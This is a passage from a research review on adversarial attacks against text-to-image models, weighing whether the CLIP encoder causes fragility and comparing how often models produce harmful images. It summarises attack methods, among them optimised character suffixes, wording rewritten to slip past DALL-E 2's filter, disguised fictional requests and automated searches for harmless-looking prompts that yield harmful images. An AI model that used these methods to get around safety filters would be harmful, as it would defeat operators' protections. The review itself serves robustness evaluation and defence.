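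Two additions would make the result much easier to interpret. Pairing each optimised suffix with a random one of the same length, using the same seeds, would show how much of the drop any nonsense would cause. The second addition is a new set of suffixes built on one of the newer models and tested on the older ones too. If Z-Image withstands Stable Diffusion's suffixes and FLUX.1 and SDXL withstand Z-Image's, the prompts transfer badly between generations. If Z-Image resists both sets, including suffixes built on a model with the same kind of encoder, the case for calling it robust is much stronger.

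## Testing whether the text encoder is the cause

When a few stray characters in a prompt remove a lighthouse from the picture, the text encoder may have turned the prompt into misleading vectors, or the rest of the model, here called the image generator, may have drawn the wrong thing from good vectors. Developers need to know which part failed because retraining an encoder takes much less compute than retraining a whole model. People choosing a model also need to know, because if the fault is specific to CLIP, a model with a different encoder should not have it.

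### Separating the encoder from the generator

A small change to a prompt passes through both parts, so its effect on the picture is roughly a product:

image change / prompt change = (encoding change / prompt change) × (image change / encoding change)

The first factor on the right describes the encoder and the second describes the generator.

The simplest test measures how much altering the prompt changes its encoding. The tester encodes the clean and altered prompts and calculates the cosine similarity between the two encodings. A score of 0.8 may be a large shift for one encoder and a small one for another, so the tester also scores harmless rewordings of the clean prompt, such as "a lighthouse standing on a rocky shore", for comparison. If the rewordings score about 0.9 and a typo scores 0.5, the encoder is too sensitive to the typo. If the typo scores 0.95 and the lighthouse is still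 missing from the image, the generator is more likely to be the cause.

Published tests usually compare CLIP's single summary vector for each prompt, but Stable Diffusion's generator receives a vector for every token. An edit can leave the summary almost unchanged and still alter the vectors that the generator uses, so a tester should compare both.

A stronger test replaces only the text encoder. T5 can't be substituted directly into Stable Diffusion because the generator was trained to use CLIP's vectors, so the new encoder's output has to closely match the old one's on ordinary prompts. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, trained encoders that meet this requirement and put them into two otherwise unchanged image models.

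Comparing models that share an encoder is easier but less conclusive. If two such models respond differently to the same prompt, the encoder can't explain the difference. If they respond alike, the cause may be the encoder or something else they share, such as training data.

### The case for the encoder

In *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023) introduced the attack that adds five nonsense characters to a prompt. They chose the characters using only CLIP's encoding, then generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 to see the effect. They used 20 simple prompts, with ten images for each.

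The average CLIP score, measured against the original prompt, fell from 0.277 to 0.203 with the best search method, a genetic algorithm that repeatedly mutates promising strings. A gradient search lowered it to 0.226 and a greedy search to 0.255. Adding five random characters lowered it only to 0.271, so most of the drop comes from the choice of characters.

Zhuang and colleagues also tried to erase one chosen thing from a scene. They had ChatGPT write ten sentences that mentioned it, encoded each with and without the mention, and kept only the numbers in the vector that shifted in the same direction for all ten. The search then tried to change only those numbers. Similarity between the picture and the chosen thing fell from 0.229 to 0.186, compared with 0.223 for random characters. The only evidence that the rest of the scene survived is a set of sample pictures.

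These results show that an attacker can plan a successful attack using only the encoder. Other parts of the model may also be weak, but a search limited to the encoder can't find those weaknesses.

Xia, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CAHS-Attack*, pushed the same idea further on the same model. Their method first changes three characters inside the prompt, then uses a tree search to choose three more to add at the end. Both stages try to move CLIP's encoding as far as possible. They tested it on 1,000 short prompts of the form "a photo of" an object and on longer prompts about the same objects, with 50,000 images for each test:

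| Attack | Short prompts, encoding similarity | Short prompts, CLIP score | Long prompts, encoding similarity | Long prompts, CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.279 | 1.000 | 0.318 |
| Five-character attack, genetic search | 0.600 | 0.257 | 0.797 | 0.318 |
| CAHS-Attack, added characters only | 0.622 | 0.259 | 0.799 | 0.323 |
| CAHS-Attack, edits inside the prompt only | 0.234 | 0.163 | 0.388 | 0.256 |
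| CAHS-Attack, both stages | 0.185 | 0.149 | 0.328 | 0.253 |

The images were damaged most where the prompt's encoding changed most, as expected if the encoder is the cause. But the edits inside the prompt alone account for 89% of the fall in CLIP score on short prompts and 95% on long ones. Some of the apparent fragility on short prompts comes from lost information that no encoder could recover, since three wrong characters can erase the object's name. Long prompts are a fairer test, and the damage there was about half as large.

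On long prompts, the two weaker attacks moved the encoding by about 0.2 without lowering the image score. The generator apparently tolerates moderate shifts, so a tester who reports only how far the encoding moved may predict failures that don't occur.

Xia and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion's weakness stems fundamentally from CLIP. Their experiments support the narrower claim that large shifts in CLIP's encoding are associated with bad images. They tested one model and didn't replace any of its parts.

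### Failures that arise after the encoder

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, used the whole model to search for adversarial prompts. At each step they generated an image, used a classifier to check for the requested object, and adjusted the added or replacement words to lower the classifier's confidence that the object was present. The object's name had to stay in the prompt, and two penalties kept the text fluent and close to the original.

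The attack succeeded for 91.1% of 1,000 kinds of object with short prompts and 81.2% with long ones. Random changes succeeded for 79.2% and 41.4%, so the attack's search added only about 12 percentage points on short prompts but 40 on long ones. Some of the successes may be mistakes by the classifier, which was a CLIP model. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that one common CLIP model correctly classifies only 76.4% of real photographs from the same categories. Du and colleagues don't report how often the classifier rejected pictures from unaltered prompts.

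Du and colleagues sorted the failures into four patterns, two of which point to the generator. In the first, one subject forms faster than another during denoising and determines the image's outline, so the slower subject never appears. For example, replacing "peak" with "peafowl" in a prompt about a mountain removed the mountain from the picture. They then encoded a mountain prompt and a peafowl prompt separately and joined the two sets of vectors. The encoder could not mix the two words this way, yet the picture still contained almost no mountain.

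This is the clearest evidence that the encoder is not the only cause, but it comes from a single pair of subjects, and the joined vectors were unlike the generator's usual input. Du and colleagues also measured how quickly 1,000 images of various subjects took shape. They found that the speeds varied widely, but don't report how often the faster of two subjects dominates the image.

In the second pattern, the model blends two things with similar outlines. A prompt for a silver salmon and a feather produced a feather shaped like a salmon. To locate the cause, Du and colleagues began a picture with the salmon prompt and switched to the feather prompt after the first few denoising steps. The feather formed along the salmon's outline, although the encoder had never received both words together. When they switched to "magician" instead, no magician appeared.

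The other two patterns concern language. Adding "and a ball" to "a photo of a bat" turns the animal into a baseball bat, but this is hard to call a fault because many people would read the sentence the same way. The order of the nouns also matters, which Du and colleagues attribute to the way language models process word order. The encoder may be responsible for this second effect.

Most of these examples add an ordinary noun that introduces a second subject. They probably show the difficulty image models have drawing two things at once, whereas the five-character attack shows a reaction to nonsense. The findings from both lines of research can therefore be correct for the prompts each one tested.

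*CAHS-Attack* includes a comparison with Du and colleagues' method that seems to contradict their results. On long prompts, it reports a CLIP score of 0.331 under their attack, slightly better than with no attack. But the FID it reports, which measures how far a set of generated images departs from real ones, is 16.3, while Du and colleagues reported 29.65. A gap that large suggests that Xia and colleagues ran a weaker version of the attack.

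Changing the generator's settings had only a modest effect. When Du and colleagues replaced one scheduler with another and kept the same encoder, success on long prompts fell from 81.2% to 76.5%. They appear to have searched for new prompts each time, so the difference may partly reflect the search.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* makes a more direct comparison. One version of its typo attack targets the encoder and is designed only to shift the prompt's encoding. Another targets the generator and is designed to spoil the image while keeping the encoding close to the original. For each version, the paper plots image damage against encoding shift. If the encoder were the whole explanation, the same shift should do the same damage in both cases. In one set of prompts, the slope was 0.21 for the encoder attack and 0.46 for the generator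 attack, so damage rose about twice as fast with encoding shift when the attack targeted the generator.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Elsewhere, the paper reports a largest gap between slopes of 0.15, which doesn't match the two figures. It also measures the shift with summary vectors, so some attacks that seemed to bypass the encoder may have changed its token vectors instead.

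### Looking at each part in turn

*Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2024) examined the input, the encoder and the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 2.1. The researchers added words to 100 prompts to try to make ten other objects appear, such as a pizza or a tractor, without using words closely related to those objects. With five added words, 35.1% of attempts produced the new object in at least one of ten images, and 17.9% of all the images showed it.

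Many of the successful words had a hidden connection with the target. One was Spanish for chicken, and another was part of a tractor maker's name. The encoder had correctly linked these obscure words to their meanings. An operator can add such words to a blocklist, but a better encoder might well make them work more often.

To examine the encoder, Zhang and colleagues picked out the adversarial prompts that CLIP itself classified as descriptions of the target. These succeeded 66.9% of the time, against 21.8% for all the prompts, averaged over suffixes of one to five words. If f is the share of prompts that fooled the encoder in this way, then

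f × 66.9% ≤ 21.8%, so f is at most about one third

Fooling the encoder was therefore the hard part, and it made the target much more likely to appear. Still, a third of the prompts that fooled it didn't produce the target in any of ten images.

To examine the denoising network, Zhang and colleagues looked at the attention map from the first step, which shows how strongly each region of the image responds to the prompt. A person could recognise the final object from this map for 83.6% of the successful prompts with one added word. The failure therefore begins early, and a program might be able to stop generating a bad image before it is finished. But the map depends on the encoder's vectors as well as on the network, so it shows when the error becomes visible but not which part caused it. They also don't report the same check on unsuccessful prompts.

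### Does a different encoder escape?

Xu and colleagues tested the open-source models on suffixes built against CLIP-based surrogates. DeepFloyd IF, which uses T5 rather than CLIP, had the largest relative drop. If the suffixes had exploited only flaws specific to CLIP, DeepFloyd should have been the least affected.

The result counts less against T5 when the tasks are separated. DeepFloyd still drew 81.5% of the attacked object prompts correctly, second only to FLUX among the open-source models. The attack made it fail on 12% of the object prompts it had previously drawn correctly, about the same as Dreamlike and less than SDXL or Openjourney. Its poor total comes largely from spatial prompts, which it already drew badly before the attack and on which its robust accuracy fell to 20.6%, the lowest of all eight image models.

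The suffixes may have worked on DeepFloyd for several reasons. T5 may share some of CLIP's weaknesses. Some suffixes may contain obscure but meaningful words, like those Zhang and colleagues found, which a good language model would encode correctly. Or any nonsense string might disrupt a generator that struggles with two objects. A test with random suffixes would have shown whether this was the case. DeepFloyd also differs in its training data and generator, so its score can't isolate the effect of T5.

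FLUX also gets its sequence of token vectors from T5, yet it had the smallest relative drop of the five models. Since another model that relies on T5 had the largest, the difference between them must come largely from the rest of the model or from how it uses the encoder.

Dreamlike and Openjourney allow the reverse comparison, since both descend from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and so started with the same encoder. Openjourney lost about five points more than Dreamlike on object prompts, but that gap could be due to chance. Hobbyists also sometimes retrain the encoder along with the generator, so a tester would first have to check that the two models' encoders still match.

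The cleanest comparison would be to train the same generator several times, each time with a different encoder. *A Survey of Diffusion Based Image Generation Models* (2023) reports that Google did something similar for its Imagen model and found that T5-XXL outperformed CLIP encoders of similar size. That experiment concerned image quality. Running adversarial prompts through such a set of models would largely settle whether the text encoder is the cause, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

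### Putting in a hardened encoder

The experiment by Abad Rocamora and colleagues comes closest. They trained a copy of CLIP's text encoder to ignore small spelling changes. For each caption S, the training looks for a version S′ with one changed character that disturbs the copy most, then adjusts the copy to reduce

‖ E_original(S) − E_copy(S′) ‖²

The copy learns to produce the same vector for a misspelt caption as the original encoder produces for the correctly spelt one. Because its training target is always the original encoder's output, the copy can replace that encoder in an existing image model without retraining the generator.

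The search for S′ is quick. It puts a space at 50 random positions, keeps the position that does the most damage, and tries 50 random characters there. It also rejects edits that create a new English word. Otherwise training would teach the encoder to treat "beer" as "bear", and a picture of a beer would count as a failure even when it matched the prompt.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues put the hardened encoders into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL and ran a fresh attack on every version, so the hardened models didn't benefit from facing prompts built for the old encoder. The results on MS-COCO captions, with both measures multiplied by 100, were:

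| Model | Characters changed | Encoding similarity, original | Encoding similarity, hardened | CLIPScore, original | CLIPScore, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 31.50 | 31.00 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1 | 55.9 | 86.6 | 27.53 | 27.96 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2 | 33.2 | 73.2 | 22.96 | 25.23 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3 | 20.4 | 60.0 | 19.45 | 22.59 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4 | 12.8 | 49.4 | 17.42 | 20.25 |
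| SDXL | 0 | 100 | 100 | 31.90 | 31.80 |
| SDXL | 1 | 67.7 | 88.2 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
| SDXL | 2 | 47.6 | 76.5 | 24.65 | 27.14 |
| SDXL | 3 | 34.2 | 64.6 | 21.45 | 24.69 |
| SDXL | 4 | 25.9 | 54.1 | 19.07 | 22.45 |

Since only the encoder changed, the improvement must come from it. With two characters changed, Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost 8.5 points with the original encoder and 5.8 with the hardened one. Across the table, hardening prevented between 23% and 36% of the loss. This is strong evidence that the encoder is a cause, although most of the loss remained after hardening.

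The generator may not account for all of the remainder, because edits still change the hardened encoder's output and several wrong characters may destroy information in the prompt. The table also shows that encoding similarity predicts the picture poorly when the encoder changes. One edit with the original encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave a similarity of 55.9 and a CLIPScore of 27.53. Three edits with the hardened encoder gave a higher similarity, 60.0, but a much worse CLIPScore of 22.59. A developer who advertised a hardened encoder by its similarity scores alone would greatly overstate the benefit to users.

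Image search can test a text encoder without involving a generator. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used captions to search for matching photographs. The original CLIP ViT-L ranked the right photograph first for 49.1% of clean captions and 30.7% after two edits. The hardened version fell from 48.7% to 40.2%, so hardening prevented more than half of the loss. Larger CLIP encoders were no more robust, and two of them also lost a third or more of their correct first results. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) applies a similar test to video frames and includes an encoder based on a large language model. These tests need little compute, but they can't show how a generator would respond.

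On clean prompts, the hardened encoder lowered CLIPScore only slightly, by 0.5 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.1 in SDXL. On a second set of captions, from Flickr30k, the drops were 0.64 and 0.03. With these captions, the hardened Stable Diffusion 1.5 also scored slightly lower than the original after a single edit, 30.37 against 30.72, and scored higher only after two. CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its caption, so it may not reflect a loss of detail or beauty. An operator should have people compare pictures from both encoders before switching.

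Hardening the encoder also reduced how often images accidentally set off the filter for explicit content after edits. With the original encoder, two edits raised the share of Stable Diffusion 1.5 images that set off the filter from 0.64% to 2.16%. With the hardened encoder, the share after two edits was 0.62%.

These results do not show that a hardened encoder resists suffixes or universal semantic triggers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained and tested only against character changes, because adding or replacing whole tokens often changes what a sentence means. Struppek and colleagues proposed an even narrower repair, which retrains the encoder to ignore look-alike letters from other scripts. Both are sensible protection against misspelt or disguised words, but an operator worried about optimised nonsense strings would need to test the defences against them before relying on either.

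Abad Rocamora and colleagues have released their encoders, so anyone running Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL can try swapping them in. In FLUX.1, the swap would protect only the CLIP encoder and leave T5 unchanged. The training method uses only an encoder's output, so it should in principle work on T5 or a Qwen model too. But it runs about 100 altered versions of every caption through the encoder, which would take a great deal of compute for the largest models.

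## Comparing how readily models produce harmful images

When a prompt asks for something harmful, a model fails if it produces the requested picture, whereas in the tests described so far it fails if its picture departs from the prompt.

### Eight models and 6,432 risky prompts

Zhang and colleagues based *T2I-RiskyPrompt* on the usage policies of seven AI companies and services, from which they derived 14 categories of risk, ranging from explicit sexual content to company logos. They gathered 12,251 prompts and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rewrite them in clear English. GPT-4o refused to rewrite the sexual prompts, so they trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 to do it. After removing near-duplicates, they filtered the prompts by generating two images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3 and two with FLUX. The 6,432 prompts that remained had produced 20,792 risky images, an average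 of about 3.2 of the four images per prompt.

They then gave these prompts to eight open-source models and scored each one by its risk ratio, which allows two tries per prompt. FLUX's risk ratio of 88.9% corresponds to

1 − √(1 − 0.889) ≈ 0.67

or 67% per image, if every prompt is equally likely to succeed. If some prompts nearly always work and others almost never do, the rate per image is closer to 89%.

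The judge is a small vision-language model with a reported accuracy of 91.8%. This figure is close to a pure sensitivity, because nearly all of the test images must have been risky. In the same test, a detector made for sexual images scored 2.2% on bloody ones, but if half of the images had been harmless, even a detector that flagged nothing would have scored 50%. The judge's rate of false alarms is therefore unknown, and a judge that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Two larger versions scored 76.5% and 89.5%, which may mean that they missed more risky images or that they were stricter.

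The table lists the models from least to most capable. Zhang and colleagues took this order from the developers of HiDream, the model in the bottom row. The column that excludes sexual content averages the other 12 categories.

| Model | Average risk ratio | Without sexual content | Explicit sexual content | Blood | Illegal trade | Logos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.0% | 76.3% | 97.6% | 67.6% | 52.6% | 73.7% |
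| PixArt | 77.4% | 83.6% | 20.8% | 91.2% | 88.7% | 52.9% |
| SDXL | 82.0% | 84.2% | 70.7% | 82.3% | 70.9% | 82.2% |
| FLUX | 88.9% | 87.7% | 95.5% | 86.3% | 78.9% | 96.5% |
| CogView4 | 88.1% | 89.5% | 76.0% | 87.8% | 82.6% | 97.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 92.3% | 93.4% | 83.4% | 92.7% | 91.6% | 98.2% |
| Janus-Pro | 88.8% | 87.4% | 97.4% | 87.4% | 54.9% | 90.5% |
| HiDream | 90.3% | 91.5% | 78.1% | 94.6% | 80.3% | 96.8% |

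PixArt has the lowest average rate of harmful images only because it rarely draws explicit sexual content. Without the two sexual categories, its average is seven points higher than Stable Diffusion 1.4's. PixArt draws blood 91% of the time when asked, so its low overall average would be a poor reason for a publisher of children's books to choose it.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that PixArt's developers deliberately limited sexual content, because explicit prompts produced images that didn't match them. Training data with few sexual images could have the same effect. SDXL, CogView4, Stable Diffusion 3 and HiDream also score at least ten points lower on explicit content than on the non-sexual categories. The newer models show no similar drop for violence, which supports the researchers' view that developers have focused mainly on limiting sexual content.

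### Do more capable models carry more risk?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce harmful images more readily, and they offer a plausible mechanism. A picture of a drug crime depends on small details, a theft on how several people and objects relate to each other, and a logo on legible lettering, all of which are hard for a weak model. From Stable Diffusion 1.4 to HiDream, the risk ratio rises by 23 to 28 points for logos and for each of the four categories of illegal activity, but by only 3 points for political figures. The mechanism explains the results for blood less well, because the risk ratio there also rises by 27 points, though blood needs neither lettering nor a careful arrangement.

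Even without Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, the two models used to filter the prompts, the other six still rank almost exactly the same by risk as by capability. But the filter may favour prompts that work on newer models in general, because it excluded any prompt that only Stable Diffusion 1.4 turned into a risky picture.

A test in the supplement to *T2I-RiskyPrompt* allows a better check. Zhang and colleagues ran all eight models on their own prompts and on five older sets, with one image per prompt, the same seed, the same general-purpose detectors and only the categories that all the sets share. The last column below averages the five older sets:

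| Model | *T2I-RiskyPrompt* | Five older prompt sets |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 69.0% | 48.6% |
| PixArt | 69.9% | 51.4% |
| SDXL | 60.8% | 39.1% |
| FLUX | 75.8% | 38.9% |
| CogView4 | 76.6% | 42.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 78.5% | 46.1% |
| Janus-Pro | 85.3% | 69.8% |
| HiDream | 76.5% | 41.9% |

A rank correlation shows how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated:

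1 − 6 · Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

The Spearman rank correlation between models' capability and risk is 0.79 on *T2I-RiskyPrompt* and −0.05 on the five older prompt sets. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 both produced fewer risky images than Stable Diffusion 1.4 on each of the older sets.

The filter may be part of the reason, but so is the wording. The older prompts are much less clear, and more than twenty times as hard for a language model to predict. Zhang and colleagues think that many of them lead to risky images through ambiguity and chance. A more capable model probably produces fewer harmful images by accident. If so, capability raises the risk when a prompt clearly asks for a harmful image, but may lower it when the prompt is vague.

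Janus-Pro is the exception, with the highest rate on all five older sets. It is a multimodal language model that both interprets and generates images. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) also reports that models of this type were more prone to generating unsafe images than the diffusion models tested, including a version of FLUX.1.

### What human judges found

A more recent study avoids both the filter and the automatic judge. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, took captions from news photographs and had an open language model turn them into harmful requests. They checked the requests with text classifiers instead of keeping those that worked on a particular image model. Eight people then rated 1,500 images from five models with the safety filters off. The table gives the share of images that contained the requested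 kind of harm, even in a mild form:

| Request | SDXL | Juggernaut-XL | AbsoluteReality | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | FLUX.1 [dev] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 32% | 50% | 54% | 36% | 66% |
| Gore | 74% | 96% | 84% | 98% | 94% |
| Stereotypes | 34% | 40% | 46% | 66% | 36% |
| Self-harm | 22% | 28% | 4% | 58% | 60% |
| Hate speech | 28% | 36% | 32% | 70% | 62% |
| Average | 38% | 50% | 44% | 66% | 64% |

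FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored higher than SDXL in all five categories, which is the best evidence that newer models comply more often with clear harmful requests. Each figure is based on only 50 images, so a gap of less than about 20 points in a single category could be chance, but the 26-point gap between the averages for FLUX.1 and SDXL is far too large to be chance.

Juggernaut-XL, a hobbyist version of SDXL, scored higher than SDXL throughout. A restraint in the original release may therefore be missing from the version someone downloads.

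AbsoluteReality depicted self-harm in only 4% of its responses to the self-harm prompts, but people found violence in 72% of them. A judge that checks only for the requested category would pass many of these images, so a tester should also count other kinds of harm.

The study shows that a model's ranking can depend on whether people or software judge its images. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 45.8% of AbsoluteReality's images for sexual prompts and 10.4% of FLUX.1's, although people rated FLUX.1 the worse of the two. Giakoumoglou and colleagues describe the automatic results as consistent with the human ones, but the two sets of results rank these two models in opposite order. One possible reason is that FLUX.1's images were milder. People rated 23 of the 250 images for sexual prompts as mild, and if most of those came from FLUX.1, a detector with a high threshold would not have flagged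 them.

FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 produce harmful images at similar average rates, but people judged 30.9% of FLUX.1's harmful images to be clearly realistic, compared with 1.7% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's. This makes FLUX.1 much more useful to someone who wants to fake a news photograph. The difference may not matter to a shop worried about customers seeing something upsetting.

*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 image generators, nearly all of them proprietary, on 669 requests for images that are dangerous because of their use, such as forged records. Capability, measured by how well a model's images matched the prompts, had a rank correlation of 0.96 with how fully the images realised the harm. But both scores come from the same harmful prompts and the same judges, so a forged record that matches its prompt will score high on both almost by definition. The result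 mainly shows that these models rarely refuse, since they refused only 2.45% of the requests on average. Testing the link between capability and harm would require measuring capability on harmless prompts.

### Plain requests and optimised ones

In *MMDT*, Xu and colleagues defined harm more broadly, with 36 categories that include gambling, alcohol and flags. They wrote ten plain requests for each, then made a second version that seemed innocent, for example by using a fictional setting, and a third that an algorithm had optimised to get past a filter. GPT-4o judged whether each image contained direct and explicit harm of the requested kind. In the harmful generation rates below, a blocked request counts as safe:

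| Model | Plain | Disguised | Optimised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 41.9% | 18.3% | 31.7% | 30.6% |
| SDXL | 32.2% | 14.7% | 30.6% | 25.8% |
| Dreamlike | 28.1% | 12.5% | 29.7% | 23.4% |
| Openjourney | 24.4% | 13.3% | 26.7% | 21.5% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 23.9% | 8.1% | 29.7% | 20.6% |
| DALL-E 2 | 12.8% | 6.9% | 24.4% | 14.7% |
| DALL-E 3 | 12.2% | 10.6% | 18.6% | 13.8% |
| Nova Canvas | 9.2% | 15.3% | 10.6% | 11.7% |

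FLUX's 41.9% for plain requests is far below its risk ratio of 88.9% in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*. The second try allowed there can't explain most of the gap, since even the lowest estimate of FLUX's rate per image was 67%. Most of it must come from the prompts, which Zhang and colleagues had selected because they produced harmful images, and from the judges. GPT-4o judged images using only the category name, while the judge in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* checked for specified details.

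Plain requests to FLUX succeeded more often than optimised ones. The optimisation replaced words that DALL-E 2's filter would catch, and FLUX ran without a filter, so the new wording had nothing to bypass and could only make the request harder to understand. The true effect is larger than the table suggests. DALL-E 2's filter had already accepted about 60% of the plain prompts, and Xu and colleagues left those unchanged. The whole drop of 10.2 points should therefore come from the other 40%, apart from random variation between images:

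−10.2 / 0.4 ≈ −26 points

Among the prompts that the algorithm really altered, harmful images from FLUX fell by roughly a quarter of all requests.

The other models don't all show the same pattern. SDXL and Dreamlike also ran without any filter, and their rates changed by less than two points in opposite directions, which is well within chance for 360 prompts. Openjourney's rate rose by 2.3 points, but a light filter had blocked 6.4% of its plain requests and only 1.4% of the optimised ones, which could explain the rise. DeepFloyd's rate rose by 5.8 points with almost nothing blocked, which may also be chance, or the invented words may happen to work well on it. The table supports the conclusion that optimised wording gives an attacker little or no advantage on an unfiltered model. The rate nearly doubled on DALL-E 2, whose filter the attack was built to defeat.

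Disguising the requests cut the harmful generation rate of every open-source model by almost half or more. Disguised requests worked better than plain ones only on Nova Canvas, whose filter let through 15.8% of the plain requests and 67.8% of the disguised ones.

### Why FLUX comes out both best and worst

In *MMDT*, the open-source models with higher robust accuracy also tend to produce more harmful images. FLUX ranks highest on both measures, and the other four models follow in the same order on each, except that DeepFloyd and Openjourney, which are nearly level on both, swap places. Both scores largely measure how often a model draws what the prompt requests. Better prompt-following will therefore raise both robust accuracy and the harmful generation rate, unless the developers have trained the model to avoid producing harmful images.

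Nova Canvas seems to escape this trade-off, but its filter blocked most of the plain requests. Among the plain requests that got through, the share that led to a harmful image was

9.2 / 15.8 ≈ 58%

which is higher than FLUX's 41.9%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only about 57 requests got through, and they may be ones that Amazon doesn't regard as harmful, such as pictures of alcohol. Still, the figures suggest that Nova Canvas owes its low score to the filter, while the model behind it may comply as readily as any other.

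The averages also cover a broad list of categories, including some that an operator may want to allow. Xu and colleagues found the models consistently weak on gambling, alcohol and protected brands. A wine merchant, for example, would want a model to draw alcohol and should exclude that category before comparing the scores.

### Harmless-looking prompts

Harmful pictures can also come from prompts that contain nothing objectionable. *ART* (2024) presents an automatic search for such prompts using two fine-tuned models. One writes a prompt, the other uses the resulting picture to generate instructions for bringing it closer to a chosen category of harm, and the first then revises the prompt. After 50 rounds, detectors discard any prompt they classify as unsafe. Each remaining prompt is used to generate five images and counts as a success if any of six image detectors flags at least one of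 them.

By this measure, 56% of all prompts written for Stable Diffusion 1.5 succeeded, compared with 58% for version 2.1 and 63% for SDXL. A later run on FLUX.1 [dev] gave similar results. Among prompts that passed the text check, 84% of those for violence and 65% of those for sexual content succeeded on FLUX.1 [dev], compared with 76% and 71% on SDXL. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was no more robust than 1.5 to prompts for sexual content, despite its filtered training data.

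These rates come from prompts that read as harmless but that a program wrote to produce harm, so they don't describe what happens to ordinary users. The same detectors flagged an image within five tries for only 6.5% of everyday MS-COCO captions. In Giakoumoglou and colleagues' study, human judges found unsafe content in at most 3.2% of images from unaltered news captions, depending on the category.

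Success also depends heavily on who is judging. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, ran the search from *ART* on newer models and scored the results with three different detectors:

| Model | Gemma 3 | LLaVA Guard | Google SafeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 45.1% | 34.4% | 1.6% |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 43.8% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
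| Safe Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 21.4% | 14.7% | 0.3% |
| Safe Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 21.3% | 15.9% | 0.1% |

The success rate for Stable Diffusion 3.5 is 45% or under 2%, depending on the detector. However, all three detectors found higher rates for the two ordinary models than for the two with added safety measures. An imperfect detector is therefore of some use for ranking models, but not for measuring how often they produce harmful images.

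### Qwen-Image, Z-Image and FLUX.2

None of these comparisons covers the open-source models that a new project would most likely consider in late 2026. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) comes closest. It tests Qwen-Image, Z-Image-Turbo and two versions of FLUX.1 on the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a set of user-written prompts from an online gallery, to see whether a safety adjustment derived from language models makes image generators less likely to produce unsafe pictures. The adjustment worked, but on Z-Image a large gain in safety came with a faster loss of fidelity to the prompt than on FLUX.1 [schnell]. There appears to be no published result for FLUX.2.

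I2P is also one of the five older sets on which capable models looked comparatively safe. In Zhang and colleagues' test, FLUX produced risky images for 23.1% of I2P prompts and Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 33.6%. A low I2P score for Qwen-Image would therefore be weak evidence of how it responds to a clear request. Anyone testing the newer models should also run a set of plainly worded requests, without first selecting those that produce harmful images on FLUX or any other model being tested.

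Until someone does this, it is safest to assume that the newer models comply at least as often as FLUX.1 when no filter is present. They follow detailed prompts well, and their encoders are language models that should encode a harmful request as easily as a harmless one. Their developers may have removed some kinds of content from the training data, and PixArt's low score for explicit images suggests this is possible. But PixArt also had a 91% risk ratio for blood, so a tester would need to check each category separately.

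## From a model's score to the risk of a deployed service

In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced at least one risky image for 79.0% of the prompts. A company that puts the model on a website needs to know instead how many harmful images its own users will see. That depends on which copy of the weights it runs, what its filters block, how it has changed the model, and who sends the prompts.

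### Which copy is running?

Most published scores apply to a developer's original release, but many people run a fine-tuned copy. In *Open Models, Open Risks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran three attacks on more than 200 models from Hugging Face to see how readily they produced unsafe images. They found that an automatic detector, used alone, substantially overstated the risk. Some of the flagged images departed from what the attacker requested, and others had visual defects that made them implausible.

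Han and colleagues therefore introduced Advanced ASR (attack success rate), which aims to count only unsafe images that still fit the request and look plausible. Suppose a detector flags 50 of 100 images as unsafe, but 15 of those no longer fit the request and another 10 are badly garbled. The ordinary attack success rate is 50%, and Advanced ASR is 25%.

The stricter count suits a company worried about people trying to make a particular harmful picture. A company worried about upsetting its users also needs the raw count, corrected for the detector's mistakes, because the stricter count leaves out gory images that nobody asked for.

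Many of the derivatives remained somewhat safe even though nobody had added explicit safeguards, so fine-tuning doesn't always make a model more dangerous. But some models that looked harmless were high-risk, and only systematic testing revealed this. A deployer therefore can't rely on a model's description to tell whether it is safe or dangerous.

Other derivatives are openly harmful. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight model-sharing sites for models whose pages advertise a use that at least one of the sites prohibits or restricts. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947, counting each version and each copy separately. The definition is broad. The largest group, models for sexualised poses, breaks the rules of only three of the seven sites that publish a policy, and more than a third of the models infringe intellectual property. The classifier that labelled the models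 had a precision of 88%, so the count includes some that don't meet the definition. It also omits models that hide their purpose.

Most of the models name the base model they were built on:

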